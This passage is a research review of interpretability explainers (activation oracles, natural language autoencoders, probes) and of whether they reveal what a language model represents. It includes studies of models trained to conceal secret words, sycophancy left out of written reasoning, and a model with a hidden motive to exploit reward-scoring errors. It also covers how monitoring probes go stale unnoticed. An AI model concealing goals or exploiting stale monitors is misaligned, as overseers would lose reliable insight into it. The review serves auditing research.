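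Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers often report their own knowledge. This is the most likely explanation, but two other factors may have contributed. The target model started as an ordinary Llama and probably still associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan after learning that this one was French, so LIT may have read some of that association from the activations. The activations may also have lacked the new facts, because the target model had learned them from biographies and interviews, and reading "My name is" may not have triggered them. In that case the verbalizer could not have read the facts from the activations, though it still gave a false answer.

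The researchers also reversed the design by teaching invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. LIT then answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the kind of detail. When both models had learned the facts, the range was 15% to 33%, so the target model's knowledge made no obvious difference. Some correct answers were probably guesses, because each kind of detail had at most ten possible values in this experiment.

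An explainer can also take its answer from the question. After the target model processed text about a New Zealand coin, LIT correctly named the New Zealand dollar when asked only for the official currency. When the question added that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

Li and colleagues didn't test activation oracles or NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues used the same shuffled design in their test with fictional people, and their oracles beat untrained copies. The names gave no clue to the answers, so some of that advantage probably came from the target model's activations.

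### The same words with different activations

In March 2026, another group tested the released oracles on safety-relevant tasks, mostly with the open model Qwen3-32B as the target. They worried about text inversion because more than half of the oracles' training examples reward recovering nearby words, so they looked for cases where the words stayed the same but the target model's situation changed.

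In one experiment, the target model received either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing. For example, the complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version only its area. The researchers chose 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's responses to both versions. They gave the oracle the activations from each phrase and asked whether information was missing. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and when the problem was complete, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

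This is the expected result if an oracle relies on nearby words. But the target model may not have detected that anything was missing, and then its activations might not have differed in a way that an oracle could report. The experiment would be more conclusive if it showed that a probe could tell the two sets of activations apart.

The researchers also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They collected prompts where the model reliably changed its answer after the user stated a preference but never mentioned that preference in its written reasoning. The oracle separated ten such responses from ten ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its training data, which tends to inflate the score.

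Another experiment used topics that Qwen refuses to discuss, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed facts that the target model withheld, but it had started as a copy of Qwen and so had learned the same facts. When the researchers ran it without any activations, it sometimes revealed more than it did with them. Its training had apparently made it less likely to refuse, so its answers were not evidence of what the target model's activations contained.

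The clearest success came from weak steering. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the target model's activations, too little to make any obvious difference to the text. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the text did not. The oracle must have used the activations, since the text contained almost no sign of pirates. This shows that oracles can detect a concept that researchers have added, but it is harder to establish whether they can detect what a model represents without steering.

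### Better oracles and secret words

*Building Better Activation Oracles* accepts many of these criticisms and tries to fix the training. To make text inversion less useful, its developers had Claude split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. These questions were the better conversational data that produced the largest gain on AObench. The developers also report significant improvement on the benchmark's test that uses identical words taken from different contexts.

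They argue that some of the earlier tests were unfair to oracles. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "no" whatever the question, so their accuracy looks like guessing even when they give "yes" a higher probability in the cases where it is correct. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This is a good reason to prefer AUC, but it can't explain the earlier result of 0.60, which was already an AUC. The two tests used different examples, and the earlier figure was very uncertain because it came from only twenty responses.

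The oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. When the developers asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen model with the full text. The comparison using one activation had given the oracle much less information than the Qwen model.

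For NLAs, the best evidence of privileged information comes from models that conceal a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compared three versions of each model, one concealing "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The researchers gave all three the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied the same NLA to each. The NLA's text named the version's own secret at 12% to 25% of prompt positions, and another version's secret at 2.8% at most.

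Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's general knowledge can explain this, because the text and the verbalizer stayed the same each time and only the target model's activations changed. The result shows that NLAs can report privileged information, but not how often they do so for an ordinary model, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces that are unusually easy to detect.

### Predicting what a different prompt would do

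An auditor more often wants to know why an ordinary model did something odd. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and three colleagues built a test of this. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), identifies what caused a behaviour by editing the prompt and rerunning the target model.

In one case, a user asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 return a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. For these inputs, it would give 2 to 9. When an AI investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused the mistake.

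CHIVE automates the whole process. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour, tries 10 to 15 edits and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. It also writes an explanation, but the researchers rely only on the measured changes because the explanation may be partly wrong.

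Each test question is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and they discard cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

A second AI agent reads the transcript and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some runs it can also use an explainer up to five times. It can't edit the prompt or intervene on the activations, since that would amount to looking up the answer. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The last column is for sparse autoencoders, whose components have labels written by language models.

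| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the explainers helped any of the agents, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target model, and with more explainer calls or more positions per call. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each explainer, without success.

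### Why the explainers didn't help

The explainers did affect the agents' verdicts. Access to the NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Results varied from case to case. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code produced by a decompiler (a tool that reconstructs source code from a finished program) as a trick to prevent the compiler from optimizing it. The agent had to estimate how likely Gemma was to give the same explanation if shown only the snippet. The NLA's text repeated the phrase about optimization at every position and never mentioned decompilers. This suggested a memorized association, and the agent correctly raised its estimate from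 0.25 to 0.72.

In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's text described a list of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. Without the NLA, the agent had slightly favoured the right answer.

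The main problem seems to be that the explainers describe what is present but not what causes the behaviour. The researchers had a language model search the NLA's text for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most of these clues repeated what the agent could already see. Adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by 0.001.

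This helps to reconcile CHIVE with the secret-word results. A secret word stands out in an explanation because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The causes that CHIVE finds are in the prompt among many other features, so an explainer helps only if it can single out the one that mattered. The researchers are unsure whether activations contain information about which feature mattered. They may contain it in a form that current explainers don't report, or finding it may require studying the model's weights and circuits.

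Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, writes in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the paper, that the test is fair and the result is a reason to think less of the explainers. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick shows from a list for a story and always included the one at the top, but in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's fame. An explainer could have pointed to the list position. But Marks doesn't think the test covers the strongest case for explainers, because it includes only questions that can be answered by editing a prompt. Explainers should be most useful where nobody can construct a suitable edit, for example when a realistic test would have to give a model the chance to do serious harm.

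CHIVE also applied a text-only baseline to four of Anthropic's published NLA case studies, including the carrot couplet and the ignored tool result. Two Claude models, whose training had ended before the NLA paper appeared, were given a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for their top five guesses at the cause. For every case, both models named the NLA's explanation among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result weakens the argument that NLAs are valuable because they suggest hypotheses nobody would otherwise consider, at least when an auditor already has a specific behaviour to explain. It is less informative about searching thousands of transcripts for behaviour that nobody has noticed.

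### Training on the measured answers

The same measurements were more useful as training data. The researchers used them to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to read their own transcripts and predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8.

They also got better at reporting whether a user's stated opinion had changed their own verdict on a moral dilemma, a task they weren't trained on. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

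Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong models.

The improvement in prediction didn't depend on privileged access, since Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen3-8B predicted itself, and vice versa. The models had apparently learned general patterns in how language models respond to prompts. Such predictions can help an auditor, but they are informed guesses from the text.

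### Controls for a fair test

The secret-word experiment tests whether the explainer reads the activations at all, while CHIVE tests whether what it reads adds anything to the text. A test should separate these questions, which are easy to confuse. An explainer could read activations accurately and still fail CHIVE if everything it read was also in the transcript.

To test whether an explainer reads the activations, researchers should keep the text the same and swap in activations from a different context or a differently trained model. They should also run the explainer without activations to see what it would have said anyway. The target model and the explainer need to have learned different information. Fine-tuning can create this difference. To avoid planting information, Li and colleagues suggest using models whose training ended at different dates or choosing questions that the two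 models answer differently. Researchers should also use a probe or a check of the target model's behaviour to confirm that the information is in the activations being tested. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the explainer is poor or the activations lacked the information.

To find out whether the explainer adds anything, researchers need to compare it with a text-only baseline under the same conditions. On some of the shuffled people, Patchscopes named the right sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27%, compared with 3% and 0% for the baseline. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question. When the researchers gave the baseline 32 attempts as well, it scored 19% on both.

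The choice of baseline model also matters, because a copy of the target model that reads the full text computes the same activations and so may have the same information as the explainer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an early run in which such a copy, trained in the same way as an oracle, performed about as well, but reports the result as too uncertain to be strong evidence. According to the paper, if the result held up, oracles would be no better than the copy for monitoring a model. They could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, or help to audit a different model. For an audit of a model that may have acquired a secret, the right baseline is therefore a capable reader without the secret. For everyday monitoring, it is the best available reader of transcripts, including a copy of the target model.

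## Whether an explainer's errors can be flagged

Tests like these measure how often an explainer is right, but an auditor usually has to decide whether to believe a particular explanation. An explainer that was wrong most of the time could still be useful if its users could tell which answers to ignore. This is hard to tell with activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs often answer even when confidence is low, and those answers read the same as confident ones.

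### What calibration means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Suppose an oracle answers 100 questions, 60 of them with a confidence of 90% and 40 with a confidence of 50%. It gets 45 of the 60 right, which is 75%, or 15 points below its confidence. It gets 20 of the 40 right, which is exactly the 50% it should be. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

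$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert = 0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 9 \text{ points}.$$

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that an oracle's confidence scores can flag its errors. An oracle that is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 40% has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures how well the scores do this, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

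Both measures appear in the work of Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, who compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an oracle's answer. They used four oracles and the secret-word task, where every answer is plainly right or wrong. Twenty secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three phrasings of the question gave 6,000 samples per method for each oracle. The methods were:

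- Token probability: the probability that the oracle gave to the tokens of its own answer.
- Agreement: the share of twenty randomly sampled answers that match the most common one.
- Stated confidence: a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is.
- Label scoring: the probability that the oracle would describe its confidence as "very high", when it has to choose from five labels.
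- Forced choice: the probability of the likeliest word when the oracle has to choose from a list of the twenty secret words.

The table gives the calibration errors in percentage points. Temperature controls how random the sampled answers are, and its default is 1.0.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 25.5 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
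| Agreement, temperature 1.0 | 5.7 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 13.4 |
| Agreement, best temperature | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 11.7 |
| Stated confidence | 58.2 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| Label scoring | 42.5 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Forced choice | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 13.1 |

The oracle's stated confidence was useless for flagging errors. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers, on average, for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to express high confidence whatever the question. Label scoring, which uses the same question, did better on every oracle, so the oracles' probabilities contained some information about correctness.

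### Agreement among repeated answers

Once the researchers had tuned the temperature, agreement among sampled answers beat token probability on three of the four oracles. This is probably because an oracle can write the same answer in several forms, and token probability covers only one of them. Token probability therefore tends to be too low, as it was for both Qwen oracles, while counting sampled answers includes the different forms.

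Agreement's advantage over token probability is mainly reliability. At the default temperature, its worst error was 17.7 points, compared with 25.5 for token probability. This matters when an auditor has no labelled examples and so can't find out which method suits a new oracle. Token probability was slightly better calibrated on Gemma-2-9B, and the two methods separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. With labelled examples, the auditor can rescale the token probability and get similar calibration from one answer instead of twenty.

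Agreement measures how consistent an oracle is, and an oracle can be consistently wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, the calibration error for Gemma-2-9B was 61 points, because the oracle kept repeating answers that were right only 22% of the time. With another sampling method, which strongly favoured the most likely answers, all ten runs gave the same answer whether it was right or not. Raising the temperature lowers agreement overall, but it can't show that a particular stable answer is false. For example, the verbalizer LIT usually named the country that suited a person's name, even when the target model had learned a different one. Sampling such an answer twenty times would probably give the same wrong country each time.

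The secret-word task may contain few errors of this kind. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the twenty secret words. Many were generic, such as "secret" or "password", and an auditor could have rejected those without a confidence score.

Even an imperfect score can help filter out wrong answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a test in which single answers about secret words were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed on it left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 items, an auditor would keep 194 answers, about 11 of them wrong, but would lose more than half of the right answers that single samples would have given.

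Forced choice separated right answers from wrong ones best, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96. It was also more accurate, finding the secret word 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% for free text. In samples where none of the twenty free-text answers contained the secret word, forced choice still found it about a quarter of the time, so the oracle had information that its free-text answers left out. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates for the oracle to choose from. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement or token probability to decide which answers to check by hand first.

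### Spending more computation on doubtful explanations

Researchers who train feature-scoring explainers had already worked on a similar problem. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) examines networks that predict Shapley values in a single pass, which are fast but sometimes badly wrong. In one example, a classifier labelled a lukewarm review of a pizza restaurant negative, and the fast explainer missed the phrase "not amazing". The paper proposes detecting such cases and using a slower method only for them.

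Researchers have tried two ways of estimating how uncertain an explanation is. One was to train the fast explainer twenty times from different random starting points and measure how much the scores varied. The other was to train another network to predict the fast explainer's error, using a sampled estimate of the Shapley values as the reference.

The user then decides what share of inputs should receive the fast explanation. If the share is 80%, the researchers sort a separate set of inputs by uncertainty and set the threshold $t$ so that 80% fall at or below it. For a new input $x$ with uncertainty $s(x)$, the explanation is

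$$E(x) = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } s(x) \le t, \\ \lambda A(x) + (1-\lambda) M(x) & \text{if } s(x) > t, \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the fast explainer and $M$ is a slower estimate that runs the target model many times. The researchers fit the weight $\lambda$ separately for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty.

The test of the detection rule compared the fast explanations with Shapley values that took much more computation. The table gives the average squared error for all inputs and for the half with the lowest uncertainty.

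| Task | All inputs | Least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Predicting how widely people share a news story | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Judging reviews on Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The rule worked very well for income and toxic text but reduced the error by only about a fifth for news stories. On the two text tasks, the network that predicted errors sorted the explanations almost as well as the true errors would have. Blending was also better than switching entirely to the slower estimate. On two tasks the slower estimate was less accurate than the fast one, but blending them still lowered the error.

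Researchers can't directly apply this method to a verbalizer, because no slower method is known to produce the right description of an activation. The nearest equivalent is to intervene on the target model, and an auditor could use a confidence score to choose which explanations to test that way. Variation between training runs has the same weakness as agreement between sampled answers, because twenty explainers trained on the same data can learn the same mistake.

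### Signs of a false claim in an NLA's text

An NLA's explanation contains many claims, some of which may be false. One explanation from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B described a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. It correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that claims about themes are true more often than claims about details. A reader can notice the contradiction and suspect an error without checking the source, but many false details don't contradict anything else in the explanation.

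The researchers also ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the nine earlier explanations contained each claim from the final token's explanation. Claims that recurred were more often true, so the researchers give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several positions. In their deletion test, removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, but the test is too noisy to be a good guide to a single claim.

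A claim can recur across NLA descriptions because the NLA tends to produce that sort of claim whatever the input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had an AI agent use NLA descriptions to work out how researchers had fine-tuned three misaligned models. Nearly every description opened with a label for the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", but only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning, usually in passing. The agent treated the recurring labels as the main finding and rarely identified the bad behaviour. Its average grade was 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 when it could only chat with the models. An auditor can check whether a claim recurs regardless of input by running the same NLA on unrelated text or on a model without the suspected behaviour.

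Researchers found all of these patterns in claims about the input, which can be checked. Nobody has shown that the patterns also hold for claims about the target model's internal reasoning.

The measured rate of confabulation depends on what researchers count. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the preceding text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, because a correct guess about the next sentence or a true remark about the model's reasoning would also lack support in the text.

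Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat. The studies used different models and definitions, and the increase was at most about 11 percentage points, so the results conflict less than they appear to. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will eliminate false claims.

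### Training false claims away

Since reconstruction doesn't reward truth, an obvious remedy is to add a reward that does. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 iterations of training. A language model read the source text and four continuations of it, then gave each NLA description a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The reward became

$$r = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},$$

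so a score of 9 added $\beta$, a score of 1 subtracted it, and a score of 5 made no difference. They chose $\beta$ so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

A short phase of supervision made the NLA's claims about the text more accurate, whereas supervision throughout training had made them vague. One source text listed the genres "indie, folk, psychedelic". The ordinary NLA described it as a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", inventing the location. The NLA supervised throughout training wrote "Music listing involving release or artist context", which is hard to fault but tells a reader very little. The short phase mostly avoided this vagueness. Its instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements, and a language model's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

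The reward did not cover claims about the target model's internal state, which could make the remaining errors harder to flag. Obvious mistakes about the input give readers a reason to be careful. An NLA that makes fewer of them may seem more trustworthy about the model's reasoning when it is not.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead of adding a judge. An ordinary reconstructor has to produce one activation from the text. Suppose the possible activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the text reveals only that the activation is one of the first two. The average of those two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so this true information doesn't improve the best single guess. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the text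 rules out (0, 1), which leaves (1, 0).

Flow-NLA reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for the open model Apertus. The descriptions were about as useful as before for answering questions about the text. Most claims still had no support in the text, so readers would need to check them just as carefully.

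### Explainers that go stale

A probe can catch false claims that a reader would miss. In Dingeto's version of Pythia-160M, trained to keep 64 chosen words readable, a separately fitted probe distinguished the NLA's true claims about those words from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the control model. When Dingeto edited explanations to include false claims that the reconstruction score would barely penalize, the probe still reached 0.95, but the control model's probe fell to 0.51, no better than guessing.

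But a probe is a good check only while it fits the target model. In another experiment, Dingeto fitted probes to models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the old probes' accuracy had fallen to near chance. A stale probe still produces a score for every activation, so its output gives no sign of the drop.

The information was still there. Dingeto collected activations from the old and new versions of a model on the same texts and fitted a matrix and a constant to convert between them. This restored the probes in every case without new labels. However, it requires someone to have kept the old version or its activations, and to realize that the probe needs adjusting.

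Other probes have kept working after much larger changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four open models that had not yet been turned into chatbots, then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. One was the developer's chatbot, and the other had been trained on 800,000 examples selected using a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separated safe requests from unsafe ones had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test never fell by more than 0.011.

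A rotation of that size does limited damage because the probe still detects most of the difference between the two groups. A 30-degree rotation by itself would preserve cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. The result is less reassuring for a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks requests. It would stay the same even if every score had shifted past the alarm level.

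The amount of further training a model receives is a poor guide to whether a probe will still work afterward. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples of refusals lowered the AUC of standard probes by 8.1 points. Probes that used an activation's distance from a set of reference activations lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

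NLAs often carry over to lightly fine-tuned models too. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the released NLAs to 20 secret-keeping versions of each of four models. The table shows the average change in FVE, separately for neutral prompts and for prompts about the secret-word game.

| Target model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
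| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Llama's NLA degraded most on the prompts that brought out the new behaviour, which are the ones an auditor would care about. A test on ordinary text would have made the NLA seem safer to reuse than it was. Heavier training of the underlying model can make an NLA unusable, as happened when the one for Qwen2.5-7B was applied to Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

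One advantage of an NLA over a probe here is that an auditor can measure its FVE on the new model without labels. A large drop is a sign that the NLA no longer fits. A steady or rising FVE is weaker evidence, for the same reason that a high one is. The Qwen NLA reconstructed the secret-keeping models' activations better than the original model's, but its descriptions of them were not necessarily more accurate.

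## What disagreement between explainers reveals about training data

An auditor who doubts an explanation can get a second one from a different explainer. If the two conflict, one may be wrong, both may be right about slightly different things, or the conflict may come from the data used to train an explainer or the target model. Finding the cause is useful because a conflict that comes from training data can reveal a fault that the auditor would have missed with only one explanation.

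### How often explainers disagree

Conflicting explanations were common well before verbalizers existed. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP to score features. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. They didn't compare raw scores, since each method has its own scale.

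The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\lvert \text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B) \rvert}{k}.$$

Suppose two explainers rank the reasons for refusing a loan. One lists income, debt and age, and the other lists income, age and savings. They share income and age, so their feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position in both lists. Only income qualifies, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

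These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. For data on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists share at least three, and random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. Disagreement was much more obvious for news articles, where every word is a feature. For the top eleven words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

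In a separate study, 25 people looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In about a third of cases they preferred one method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no way to decide; and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

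### Explainers that answer different questions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of this disagreement has little to do with quality. They trained a network on data from a known formula,

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_2$ is 2 on average. Consider a case where $X_2$ is exactly 2. A method that measures how fast the output changes as $X_2$ changes should give it a score of 1. A method that measures its contribution compared with a value of zero should give 2, and one that compares it with the average should give 0. So $X_2$ can be important or irrelevant, depending on the method, and all three scores are correct.

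Explanation methods can disagree even about a feature with a simple effect. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for groups of inputs where explanations agree, points out that this can happen when the feature is correlated with others, because the methods fill in hidden features differently.

Verbalizers can also disagree because they read different things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a deliberately misaligned model whose hidden motivation was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned these scoring errors as a general phenomenon. NLAs for a later layer didn't, although they often mentioned particular habits that resulted from it. An auditor who compared the two might have thought one was wrong. It therefore makes sense to check that both explainers cover the same layer, position and question before looking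 for a fault.

### Differences due to chance

Explanations can also differ by chance. Sampling repeatedly from one oracle can produce different answers, and retraining the target model on the same data can change its explanations.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured the effect of retraining. They trained several copies of a network on the same images, changing only the random seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). They explained each copy's predictions with SHAP, then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two copies an explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the pair is

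$$1 - 2\,\lvert M - 0.5 \rvert.$$

A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a consistency of 1. An accuracy of 0.97 gives 0.06.

The average consistency was only 0.07 for a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and 0.33 for one that detected fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays. The X-ray explanations differed in the lungs and heart as well as in the background. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, had a consistency of 0.94 on the digits. Watson and colleagues attribute the low consistency to the networks rather than the explainer, partly because standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly related to consistency. They suspect that each copy of a network learns a different set of accidental patterns.

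This test is strict because a classifier can separate two sets of explanations by small, regular differences that wouldn't change a doctor's conclusion. A consistency of 0.07 therefore doesn't mean that the explanations contradict each other 93% of the time. It is also unsurprising that support vector machines are stable, since their training has a single best solution that doesn't depend on the seed. But the experiment does show that two target models trained on the same data can have different explanations.

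The type of model also affects the explanation. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models that make identical predictions give importance to different features in more than a third of cases. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one explanation and age in the other. Both explanations may be faithful, because the models may have reached the same rating in different ways.

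### Telling the explainer's data from the target's

Other conflicts come from training data. An explainer may have learned a habit from its own data, such as mentioning a certain object whenever it is visible. Or the target model may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia detectors that relied on a metal token in the X-ray. The token indicated which hospital the image came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

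Two comparisons can separate the effect of the explainer's training data from the effect of what the target model learned. Researchers can keep the target model fixed and train the explainer on different data. If the explanations change, they depend on the explainer's data. Researchers can also keep the explainer fixed and train the target model on different data. If the explanations change by more than they would after retraining on the same data, they depend on what the target model learned.

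In an invented example, two explainers each name the parts of an X-ray that mattered to a target model that detects pneumonia. Explainer A learned from X-rays with labels for organs and for objects such as hospital tags, while explainer B's training X-rays had labels for organs only. On 100 X-rays that all show a tag, A names the tag 70 times and B never does. The target model may be using the tag, which B has no way to report, or A may just have learned to mention tags.

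The developers have already varied the explainer's data, and the result fits both possibilities. So they train a new target model on the same X-rays with the tags painted out, and rerun both explainers on the original 100 images. The table shows how often each explainer would name the tag.

| Explainer | Original target model | New model, if the original used the tag | New model, if A has a habit |
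|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 70% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An intermediate result, such as 40%, would suggest both that A has a habit and that the original model used the tag. B's figures are the same in every column, so an unchanged explanation is not evidence that the target model uses no shortcuts. The developers would also need several target models of each kind, because retraining alone can change an explanation.

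Once someone suspects the tag, they can test it more easily by covering it and seeing whether the prediction changes. The two comparisons are more useful for claims about things that nobody can cover, such as a model's motives.

Researchers have already used parts of this design on verbalizers. The secret-word comparison in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* varied only the target model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues went further. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-keeping version, which removed what the two had in common, and gave the NLA only the difference. The NLA named the secret word for most of the models, and extra training on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't trained on.

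### Explanations that depend on the explainer's data

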